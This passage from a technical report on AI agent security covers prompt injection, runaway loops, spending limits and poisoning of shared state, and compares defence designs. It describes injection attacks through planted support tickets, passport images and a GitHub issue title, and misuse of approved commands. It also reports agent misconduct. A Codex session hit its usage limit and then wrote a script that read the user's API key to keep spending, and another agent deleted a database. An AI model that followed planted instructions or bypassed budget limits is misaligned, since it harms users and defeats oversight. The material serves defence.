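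*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a similar limitation. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. Those numbers depend on how much each company publishes as well as on how its agents behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

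Companies could detect more of the extractions they now miss by recording the number of customers whose rows each credential reads. A database or tool server that enforces a cumulative quota already has to keep that count.

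## Injected instructions: can an agent hold credentials and read untrusted text?

An attacker can open a ticket that tells the support agent to look up another customer's payment history. The model treats this instruction as part of the request and writes an ordinary tool call, which uses the agent's token, so the attacker doesn't need to steal it.

Every check passes because the token is valid, the account has permission to run the query, and the reply goes to the person who wrote the ticket. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so a company must also verify who the agent is acting for.

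### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, and it has a reliable fix. It happens when a program pastes a customer's words into a database command, so a customer who types part of a command can change what it does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and the customer's text separately. The database treats the text as a value, even if it reads like an instruction, so it can't change the command's structure.

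A language model has no such gap, because its instructions and data arrive in one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named "prompt injection" after SQL injection because both have this problem. The harness can label the ticket as data, but the label is more text in the same stream. Training can make the model give less weight to instructions in a ticket, but this is a learned tendency, and an injected instruction that fails once may work the next time. The model also can't ignore every request in a ticket, because answering requests is its job.

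Labelling had very different results in two tests, whereas a query parameter works the same way on every database that supports it. Both tests tried "spotlighting", which marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and both used AgentDojo, the benchmark of ordinary and attacked tasks on which Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 35% of the time with spotlighting and 31% without it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that spotlighting cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 45% to 0.3%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 85% to 62.5%. The tests used different models and may also have marked the text differently.

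An injected instruction also stays in the conversation, so the model processes it again at every later step. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on tasks that took four tool calls. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the instruction arrived with the first result, 15% with the second, 6% with the third and never with the fourth. The tasks in each group may have differed in other ways, but an earlier instruction has more steps left to influence.

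### The Supabase tickets

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a set-up using Supabase, a database platform for app developers. In their scenario, a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects through Supabase's tool server with an account that bypasses all row-level access rules (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). One ticket contains an attacker's instructions to the agent. Cursor follows them, reads private data from elsewhere in the database and writes it into a text field that the attacker can see.

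Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its tool server doesn't bypass row-level rules, which the database still enforces. But the tool server may connect with higher privileges, as it did here. This distinction doesn't help the people whose data leaks, but it does suggest a remedy, which is to connect the server through an account with fewer privileges.

Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. It also experimented with models that flag dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that "is very much a failing grade".

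Supabase also lets developers limit the agent to one project, to certain groups of tools or to read-only access. The documentation recommends read-only mode, but developers have to turn it on. Read-only mode would have blocked the last step of the demonstration, because the agent couldn't have written the stolen data into the ticket. The agent could still have read the data, and another tool might have sent it out. Supabase's main advice is therefore never to connect an agent directly to production data. As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no reported case of a customer suffering a leak through the tool server.

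### Trend Micro's tickets and passport

Read-only access also depends on which layer enforces it. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, research from the security company Trend Micro, describes a simulated support agent that used a popular tool server for PostgreSQL. One database held both customers' tickets and a table of login tokens and API keys. The tool server was supposed to make every query read-only, but a query containing several commands could escape that restriction. A planted ticket led the agent, in two tool calls, to read the secrets and post them in the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them.

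Datadog, a monitoring company, disclosed the flaw in August 2025. The vulnerable version, which had more than 100,000 downloads, stayed on Docker Hub, a library of ready-made containers, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026 and Docker removed it. TrendAI argues that the flaw mattered little until an agent used the server, because no employee would accidentally type a query that exploited it. Supabase's read-only mode should resist this trick because it uses a database account without write permission.

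TrendAI's second demonstration needed no software flaw. A triage agent only had to read new tickets and set their priority, but its account could change the whole database. A planted ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption functions and a passphrase from the attacker. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported nothing unusual. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The company might recover the passphrase from the database's logs, but many self-hosted databases keep those logs only briefly.

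TrendAI went through seven versions, with help from ChatGPT, to write a ticket that worked reliably. The researchers reproduced the attack on six models from 2024 and 2025. There was no bug to patch, but giving the agent an account that could change only a ticket's priority would have prevented the encryption.

In the third demonstration, an agent copied details from customers' passports into a database. Hidden text in one passport image led it to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, which a confirmation page then displayed. TrendAI tried 200 such texts on each of 13 models. Most major developers had at least one model that leaked data at least once. This shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but the result doesn't distinguish a model that leaked once in 200 attempts from one that leaked every time.

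### Approved commands in three coding agents

In October 2025, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described attacks on three popular agents. Each agent let the model run certain commands without asking the user, for routine work such as searching files or running a project's tests. Some of these commands have options that can start another program or write a file. The harnesses didn't adequately check the options, so Trail of Bits could run code of its choice on each agent with a single prompt and no human approval.

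One agent blocked command options that are well known for running programs. Trail of Bits found two other approved commands without such checks, and used one to create a file and the other to run it. In another agent, the harness built the search command and let the model supply only the search term, but the search program could interpret the term as an option. Developers can prevent this by adding a separator before the term, which tells the program to treat everything after it as data. The separator does the same job as a query parameter, and it works because the program follows fixed rules.

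Trail of Bits typed these prompts directly, but reports that they also work from code comments, project files and logs. It withheld the products' names because their developers were still handling the reports, and it doesn't describe any fixes. It recommends sandboxing as the main defence, which makes sense here because the attack runs a program on the developer's machine. A sandbox would have given little protection in the Supabase and TrendAI demonstrations, where the agent misused a database connection it needed for its work.

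### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have started planting instructions where agents will find them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint, which both found such instructions on live web pages. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Criminals are also developing tools for these attacks (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

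These findings show that people are trying to attack agents, but not that an agent obeyed and harmed someone. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Because these were research demonstrations, they are not evidence that attackers are using the same methods.

The clearest case with real victims involves Cline, a coding agent whose developers used another agent to sort new GitHub issues, which are public bug reports or requests. Whenever anyone opened an issue, the harness put the issue's title into a prompt for Claude Code, which had permission to run shell commands and write files. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that a stranger could therefore get the agent to run a command by writing it in the title.

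The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the problem on 9 February 2026, after testing it on a copy of Cline's project. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the company published a corrected version and revoked the token after about eight hours. It describes OpenClaw as a legitimate open-source project and says the attacker delivered no malicious code. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though one machine can download a package more than once.

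The unauthorised release and the stolen token are certain, but the evidence that injection led to the theft comes from outside analysts. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the flaw that Khan had disclosed. It describes an attack that combined injection, weak handling of credentials and a poisoned cache of files that later automated jobs reuse. LWN relays a similar account from the grith.ai blog. The timing supports this explanation, although one headline in the AI Incident Database's record still calls the poisoned cache "suspected".

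Unlike the attackers in the demonstrations, Cline's attacker ended up with a stolen credential. But the attack began with an agent that had far more access than it needed to sort issues. Sorting means reading issues and adding labels, and neither task needs a shell.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Since nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted text, one response is to limit what an agent can do after it has read some. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

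The third part is the hardest to recognise. Willison points out that an agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click. In TrendAI's passport case, the agent only had to write to a database field that the attacker could read. Egress control wouldn't have stopped that, because the agent itself never contacted an outside address.

The trifecta describes theft, so it doesn't cover TrendAI's encrypted email addresses, which never left the database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to cover harmful changes as well. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

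- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent may also switch properties partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the internet and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

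Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents but doesn't report a test, so the rule has no measured attack rate. How much useful work an agent loses depends on which property it gives up. The support agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' tickets, looks up payments, and sends replies and notes.

| Property the support agent gives up | How it would work | What the company loses |
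| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy input | It answers only employees' questions | It can't read customers' tickets |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It uses only public help pages | It can't confirm a double payment |
| Changes and external messages | An employee approves every reply and note | Most of the time the agent was meant to save |

With 300 tickets a day and one reply and one note for each, the last option requires 600 approvals a day, which would take five hours at 30 seconds each. Anthropic's paid testers became much worse at refusing dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so the later approvals might not provide much protection. Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without thinking, even in a design that follows the rule.

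The narrow permissions described earlier are a better compromise because they limit the agent to the ticket writer's own payments and address. The agent still nominally has all three properties, but the ticket writer, who might be the attacker, can only expose their own data. This protection fails if the agent needs internal fraud notes, or if a note it writes leads another agent to pay out money. An employee could approve refunds above a certain amount, while ordinary replies go out without review.

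The Rule of Two also does little to prevent honest mistakes. PocketOS's agent apparently wasn't following planted instructions when it deleted the database, so an agent limited to trusted input could have done the same without breaking the rule. For this reason, Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### CaMeL: plan before reading

The Rule of Two limits a whole session. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to let an agent have all three properties while keeping untrusted text from influencing its decisions. A privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request without reading the untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool uses it.

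Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise a customer's ticket and email the summary to the address in the customer's account. The privileged model plans to fetch the ticket, have the quarantined model summarise it, get the address from the account and send the email. The ticket may contain an instruction to send the summary to someone else. The quarantined model might follow it and return a different address, but the plan doesn't use an address from the ticket. If a badly written plan did use one, the software would have a record of its source, and a policy could block the email.

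This design resembles a parameterised query, because the plan fixes the structure before the untrusted text arrives. It is also rigid, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next, and CaMeL restricts how that content can change the plan.

Wen and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64% without a defence, and used about seven times as many tokens. The comparison comes from a team with a competing design and uses a small, older model that may be poor at writing complete plans in advance, so a better planner could complete more tasks. CaMeL's protections may also not be the only reason every attack failed, because an agent that does less gives attackers less to exploit. In the same test, another design, IsolateGPT, also stopped every attack but completed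 only 6% of ordinary tasks.

### AgentSys: let a temporary agent read the results

AgentSys, the design by Wen and colleagues, lets the main agent keep planning as it goes but doesn't let it read raw tool results. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies which items it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the result, extracts those items and returns them in structured form. The harness then discards the worker's conversation, so a planted instruction can't stay in the main agent's context for the rest of the task.

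A worker sometimes needs another tool to finish its job. If that tool can change something or send a message, a separate validator model compares the call with the user's original request. The validator receives the earlier calls but not their results. If it rejects a call, another model removes text that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut successful attacks from 30.66% to 0.78%, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 63.54% to 64.36%. Wen and colleagues attribute the rise to shorter conversations, which help the model stay on task. With AgentSys, the agent used about four times as many tokens. On a second benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks still succeeded.

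The researchers also tested attackers who knew how AgentSys worked. When another model repeatedly refined the planted text, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. The returned data can carry an attack, since a field that should hold a name can hold an instruction instead. The main agent also checks this data less strictly than the description suggests, accepting any valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) without enforcing the exact fields it asked for.

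The validator also doesn't review a worker's calls to read-only tools, such as the support agent's payment lookup. A worker that followed instructions planted in a ticket could look up another customer and hide the answer in a text field. AgenTRIM's default labels had the same weakness.

### AgentVisor: check the call without reading the text

In AgentVisor, the design by Ying and colleagues, the main agent still reads everything, including the planted text. A second model, the visor, audits each tool call before it runs. To keep planted text from influencing the visor, the design gives it the company's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up history of earlier calls, but not the raw results. Anthropic's auto mode keeps tool results from its reviewer for the same reason.

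The visor checks, in order, whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If a call fails a check, the visor explains the problem and restates the legitimate goal, and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. Agents under indirect attack completed 67% of their users' tasks when they could try again, compared with 13% when Ying and colleagues just blocked suspicious calls. But the revised call isn't audited again, so a repeated mistake would go through.

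Ying and colleagues report that with AgentVisor, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time and scores on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points. That average combines tests of direct and indirect injection. With GPT-4o, scores fell by 2.9 points in the direct tests and did not fall in the indirect ones. The indirect scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be with 40 tasks, so a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor.

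| Design | Model | Attack success without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed without and with it | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, as rerun by Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% and 0% | 63.54% and 29.97% | 7.4 times the tokens |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% and 0.78% | 63.54% and 64.36% | 4 times the tokens |
| AgentVisor, against the strongest indirect attack | GPT-4o | 45.14% and 0.69% | 85% and 85% | 1.4 times the time |

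All three rows come from AgentDojo, but AgentVisor's numbers aren't directly comparable with the others because the model and baseline differ. Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, including one aimed at the visor. They left out automatically optimised attacks, although the AgentSys results suggest that repeatedly refining an attack can make a difference.

### When the user's request is the untrusted text

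These designs best suit cases where a trusted person makes the request and the hostile text arrives later. When an employee asks for a summary of a web page, the request states a goal that the attacker didn't write. CaMeL can plan from that goal, and the checking models in AgentSys and AgentVisor can compare a suspicious call with it.

The support agent takes its request from the ticket, which an attacker may have written. If the company treats the ticket as the user's request, an attacker who asks to see another customer's payments could pass all of AgentVisor's checks. Looking up payments is part of the agent's role, the call serves the stated goal, and the customer number matches the request. To block the call, the visor would need a clear instruction from the company to discuss only the ticket writer's own account, and would have to apply it correctly.

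The company could instead treat the ticket as untrusted data, with "answer this ticket" as the trusted request. But then the checking model can't read the ticket, so it can't determine whether the customer asked about a double payment or a changed address, and therefore which calls are necessary.

A more reliable check is to have the ticket system, rather than either model, fill in the customer number. The company can also write the plan for common requests in advance, so that a ticket about a double payment always leads to the same lookup. The model would still interpret the customer's words and write the reply, but text in the ticket could no longer affect whose records the agent opens. The agent would have to pass unusual requests to an employee.

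### Whether training still matters

Narrow permissions make training much less important for preventing theft, because even a model that follows every planted instruction can't open another customer's records. TrendAI argues that hardening the model is necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can look for new wording while the agent's access stays the same. Attacks rarely succeed against current models, but that objection still holds when attackers can try many times.

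Training matters more in designs that use one model to check another. AgentSys relies on its validator, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge may approve a harmful call. AgentVisor's visor kept indirect attacks below 4% with every model that Ying and colleagues tried in that role, so it doesn't need the strongest model available, but it does need one that can detect a call that doesn't belong.

A well-trained model also gets more work done under attack. In Wen and colleagues' test, agents with AgentSys completed 64% of tasks without an attack and 53% under attack, even though almost none of the attacks succeeded. A model that ignored the planted text would presumably lose less time to blocked calls and retries.

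Planted text can also make an agent report something false without making it call the wrong tool. Suppose a worker in AgentSys reads a ticket and can return only "true" or "false" for whether anyone promised the customer a refund. The answer can't carry an instruction, but text planted in the ticket can still lead the worker to return "true" when nobody did. The main agent would then write an ordinary, permitted note, and the refund agent would pay.

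## Runaway loops: where should the limit on turns and spending sit?

The support agent's loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool, so a programmer can't tell in advance how many times it will repeat. By contrast, a program that emails a list of 300 customers stops at the end of the list. Whether the agent continues depends on how the model responds to the latest result, which may be an error from a tool or a message from another agent. The same code can therefore stop after three turns on one ticket and run for 300 on the next.

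### How agents get stuck

The simplest runaway loop is a retry, like the support agent's repeated attempts at a failed lookup. Sometimes the harness causes the retry by prompting the model to repeat an answer that the harness couldn't parse. Retries do the most harm when the first attempt worked. If the refund tool pays a customer but its confirmation never arrives, the agent may pay her twice.

An agent can also keep repeating a call that succeeds, such as checking every few seconds whether a bank transfer has arrived. Each check needs another model call, in which the model rereads the whole conversation. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026), an analysis by the software company Relux Works of its own logs, describes this problem in Codex. In goal mode, the harness restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, even when the agent was only waiting. Only 52 of the company's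 3,808 sessions used goal mode, but they accounted for half of all input tokens. Some of those sessions were probably large jobs anyway, so not all of those tokens were wasted. Still, loops like this can use up a week's quota in a day, or send so many requests to a shared service that other programs can't use it.

Two agents can keep triggering each other. Suppose a supplier also uses an agent to answer its email. The support agent thanks the supplier's agent for an update, the supplier's agent replies that it was happy to help, and that reply opens a new ticket. Each ticket takes only two or three turns, so neither company's harness records a long run, but both companies pay for the exchange.

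Developers can also build a cycle into a workflow. For example, one agent drafts replies to customers, and another returns any draft that breaks company policy. If the second agent never accepts the draft, the two steps repeat indefinitely. Any lasting action in the cycle also repeats, so each pass might add another note to the customer's file.

Most of these loops also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The harness must then end the conversation or shorten it. If the shortened version leaves out the failed attempts, the model may try them again.

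Attackers can cause runaway loops. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study in which induced chains of tool calls raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658, while the agent still completed its task.

### What a loop costs

Long runs are expensive because each model call rereads everything before it. If the first call reads *a* tokens and each turn adds *d* more, then *n* calls read this many tokens in total:

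*n* × *a* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term is the original instructions and ticket, which the model reads *n* times. The second is the growing history, which increases with the square of *n*. The table assumes that the first call contains 10,000 tokens, each turn adds 2,000, and a million tokens cost $3.

| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
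| 20 | 0.58 million | $1.74 | $0.30 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $125 | $14 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $491 | $51 |

With caching, the provider keeps a processed copy of the earlier text and charges less for rereading it. The last column assumes that all reread text costs a tenth of the normal price. This makes the long runs about 90% cheaper, but doubling the turns from 200 to 400 still nearly quadruples the bill. The discount disappears if the cached copy expires between calls or the harness changes the beginning of the conversation.

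Shortening the conversation slows the growth in cost. If the harness never lets it exceed 100,000 tokens, the model reads at most 40 million tokens over 400 turns, which cost $120 without caching. The cost then grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the loop can still run forever.

The formula leaves out the model's output, which costs more per token but is often short. At $15 per million tokens, 500 tokens of output a turn would add only $3 over 400 turns. The formula also covers only one agent. Microsoft includes both output and parallel agents in its 2026 description of TokenOps, an open-source system for controlling the cost of agents. In that description, the number of calls is the number of sequential steps multiplied by the number of parallel agents. Ten helper agents that each ran for 200 turns would cost about $1,250 without caching.

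### A search for loops without an effective bound

An effective bound is a limit on turns, time or spending that covers the whole repeated path and doesn't depend on the model's output. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published code for loops that lack one. Their scanner, IAL-Scan, analyses an agent's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored text, exits and limits. This is necessary because developers use different frameworks (libraries for building agents), which can hide a loop in their settings.
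2. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, and finds groups of steps that can lead back to themselves.
3. It keeps the groups that a working agent can reach and that repeat costly actions or add to the stored text.
4. It identifies what decides whether each loop continues, then checks whether an effective bound covers the repeated path.

An exit that depends on the model to stop requesting tools doesn't count as a bound. A turn limit on one agent inside a larger cycle doesn't count either, unless it also limits the cycle.

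Hou and colleagues ran the scanner on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The sample included applications built with eight common frameworks and excluded tutorials and isolated examples. The code analysis found 340 possible failures in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers checked each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The loops in the other six reports had an effective bound, but in a place or form the scanner hadn't recognised.

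| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Agents talking to each other without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

According to Hou and colleagues, 65 of the 68 failures could run up model costs, 19 could fill the context and five could exhaust the rate limit of an outside tool.

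One of the failures was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for AI software. The assistant's code calls the model and checks whether the answer contains a tool call or usable text. If it finds neither, it adds a message asking for a real answer and calls the model again. Nothing limits the attempts or the time, so a model that kept returning empty answers would keep the loop running, and the conversation would grow with each call.

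The scanner found failures in 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. Two other methods found seven failures it had missed, and Hou and colleagues tried those methods only on the 264 projects with candidates. The language model's filtering also varied, keeping only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed failures when the researchers repeated the whole process twice.

The study also doesn't show that anyone lost money, because Hou and colleagues examined code rather than bills. A loop without a bound might stop after two turns every time it runs. They left out loops that make no progress but look normal in the code. For example, an agent with an effective bound of 500 turns could still reword the same failed search 200 times and waste $125.

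### Documented bills

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the best-documented case of a costly runaway loop. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour at a total cost of about $50,000.

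The loop also disrupted live transactions, because the agent could write to the company's billing databases. Read-only access would have prevented the disruption but not the bill. The calls cost about $3.30 each, compared with an average of 63 cents in the 200-turn example, so some may have been to paid services other than a language model. The company is unnamed, so the case is hard for outsiders to check.

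An agent can also overspend in very few turns. In May 2026, a user told an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent set up five large servers on AWS, and the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). Cross writes that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, and that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, notes that the story depends on accounts from a network operator and the user. A turn limit might not have helped, because an agent can order five servers in one or two calls, and the servers keep costing money after the agent stops.

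Agents can run up a high bill without getting stuck. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, posted a bill of $1.3 million for 30 days' use of the company's models. About 100 agents had made 7.6 million requests, at an average of 17 cents each, while doing assigned work such as reviewing code. An alarm based only on total spending couldn't distinguish this from a runaway loop.

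Evidence of outages is weaker. Cyera names runaway loops among the causes of 30 service and physical disruptions, but those 30 also include stalled robotaxis and navigation failures.

### What each layer can count

| Where the limit is | What it can stop | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Too many turns or too much spending in a run | Other programs that restart the run, and scripts that make their own paid calls |
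| Tool server | Repeated refunds, emails or lookups | Model calls between those actions |
| Sandbox | Programs that use too much processor time or memory | Paid calls over a permitted connection |
| Provider | Further spending on the account | Everything spent before the limit takes effect, and spending elsewhere |

The harness is the most natural place for a turn limit because it makes the model calls and can refuse the next one before it costs anything. But the limit has to cover the outermost loop. Suppose the support agent has a limit of 20 turns per run, and a second agent checks its drafts. Each rejection starts a new run with another 20 turns. After 50 rejections, the support agent has made 1,000 calls and spent $87 without exceeding its limit. The company also needs a limit on the number of drafts, or one budget for the whole ticket.

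That budget needs a single counter. Microsoft's engineers gave a research agent and a summarising agent a joint budget for each run, but each agent's process kept its own count. With a $2 budget, the two together could have spent $4. Every test passed, because each process stayed within the limit it was checking. The engineers fixed the bug with a shared record of spending that both agents check before a call and update after it. Microsoft argues that gateways, which relay requests to model providers, have a similar weakness because they usually count spending by key or team and can't identify which calls belong to the same run.

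A sandbox can limit processor time, but that does little to limit spending on models, because the model runs on the provider's computers while the agent's process mostly waits. At three seconds a call, 200 turns take ten minutes but may need only a few seconds of local processor time. A limit on elapsed time works better, as long as no other program restarts the agent when its time runs out.

The tool server is the best place to prevent repeated side effects. If the refund tool accepts only one refund per order, an agent stuck in a loop can't refund the same order twice. A limit on calls per minute also protects the service behind the tool. But the tool reports a refusal as an error, and the model may respond by trying again. Model calls can then continue after the refunds stop, so the harness should end the run after several refusals.

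A limit can also prompt an agent to find a way around it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a Codex session that reached its limit and then wrote a script that read the user's API key from a settings file and made calls that OpenAI billed separately from the subscription. The calls cost $453 in one day. Codex's own request log didn't show them because they came from the script rather than from Codex itself.

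A sandbox can't track spending, but it could have helped here by hiding the key or blocking the script's network connection. A company can also keep its keys in a proxy outside the sandbox, as in Willison's prototypes, and have the proxy track spending. Every paid call then has to go through the proxy, including calls from scripts the agent writes.

### Spending limits at the provider

Only the provider can count every call on an account, whichever program makes it, so a limit set there also protects against bugs in the harness. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, another user reports that a Codex feature produced about one summary a minute for long periods without a request. A turn limit on the user's own agents would not have stopped it.

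A spending limit doesn't always stop spending. The user whose Codex session wrote its own script had set a monthly limit of $600 but received a bill for $812. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent used by Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing company Maxio, wasted that amount in a weekend. Jenkins had set the agent's account to add another $1,000 whenever it ran out, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026). Companies should check whether a limit blocks the next call, sends an email or charges the card again.

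Cloud providers may also calculate the cost too late. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS logs a model call or a new server within minutes, but the cost appears in its billing data about a day later. The $50,000 loop lasted less than an hour, so an alarm based on billing data would have gone off long after the loop ended. An alarm based on the activity log could have gone off within minutes, though perhaps still after thousands of calls.

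Rate limits don't have this delay. If a provider allows one million tokens a minute, an agent can't spend more than $180 an hour at $3 per million. That gives people time to notice, but over a 60-hour weekend the loop could still cost $10,800. A monthly cap that takes effect immediately would set a firm maximum, but it can cause an outage. If one bad ticket uses the month's budget on the first night, the support agent can't answer anyone else until an employee raises the cap.

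For these reasons, the main limit should apply to each run and be checked before each call, with the provider's cap as a backstop in case the run's counter fails. Training can make a model more likely to recognise that it's stuck, so fewer runs would reach the limit. But Microsoft doesn't let a model decide when to stop a run, because the agent would then be enforcing its own limit.

### When a long task is legitimate

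The main objection to fixed caps is that they also stop useful work. An agent rewriting a large program may need hundreds of turns, and stopping it at turn 200 can waste everything it has spent by then. Long tasks are becoming more common. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of Codex in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

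Caps can also become outdated quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the value of OpenAI researchers' use at the prices customers pay. If spending doubles roughly every month, a monthly cap set at ten times normal spending would start to block ordinary work in less than four months.

But a generous cap can still prevent most of the damage. A $500 limit would be far above the cost of any normal support ticket, yet it would have cut the $50,000 bill by 99%. Companies can also set different limits for different jobs, since a support ticket that usually takes four turns doesn't need the same allowance as a coding project.

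Another approach is to change how the agent works before stopping it. TokenOps switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt when a run reaches about 80% of its budget, and it can tell the agent to answer with the information it already has. If the next call might exceed the budget, TokenOps limits the length of the answer or stops the run. If an action keeps producing the same result, a separate rule sends the agent a correction, then stops the run if the repetition continues.

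Microsoft tested this approach in 27 trials. Average spending fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents a run, and the number of runs finishing within budget rose from 18 to 26. This suggests steering can save runs that a simple cap would have stopped. However, the trials were small and cheap, and finishing within budget doesn't mean the answer was right. The rule for repeated actions could also miss an agent that changes its search slightly each time, or interrupt one that is correctly waiting for a slow job.

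The harness can also pause the run at the limit instead of ending it. It saves the work and prompts an employee to approve or refuse another $50. If few runs reach the limit, the employee gets far fewer requests than if every action needed approval, and so has more time to check whether the agent is making progress. A run that pauses overnight may have to wait until morning.

Pausing or stopping an agent can leave its task half finished. The support agent might have written a note that a refund is due but not yet checked whether the customer had already received one. The harness should mark the note as incomplete, or the refund agent may treat it as a finished decision and pay.

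## Shared-state poisoning: who should check what agents write for one another?

The support agent's notes are shared state, which is anything one agent or session writes and another later reads. Agents share state in several forms:

- long-term memory, where an agent saves facts and preferences for later sessions
- document stores, which agents search for policies and past cases
- database rows, such as the notes in a customer's file
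- configuration files, which hold an agent's standing instructions and scheduled tasks
- messages between agents

A false entry in any of them can outlast the conversation that produced it and mislead every agent that reads it.

### How a false entry becomes trusted

Poisoning takes three steps:

1. An agent writes a false or hostile entry, for example because a customer misremembers a phone call or an attacker hides an instruction in a ticket.
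2. The store keeps the entry without a record of its origin.
3. Another agent retrieves the entry alongside accurate ones and acts on it as trusted experience.

Much of the harm from the refund note comes from its failure to record where the approval came from. The refund agent can't tell that the only evidence is the customer's claim of a promise made by phone. A later summary of the customer's file may leave out even more. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "memory laundering" when an agent reuses bad content after a summary has changed its form.

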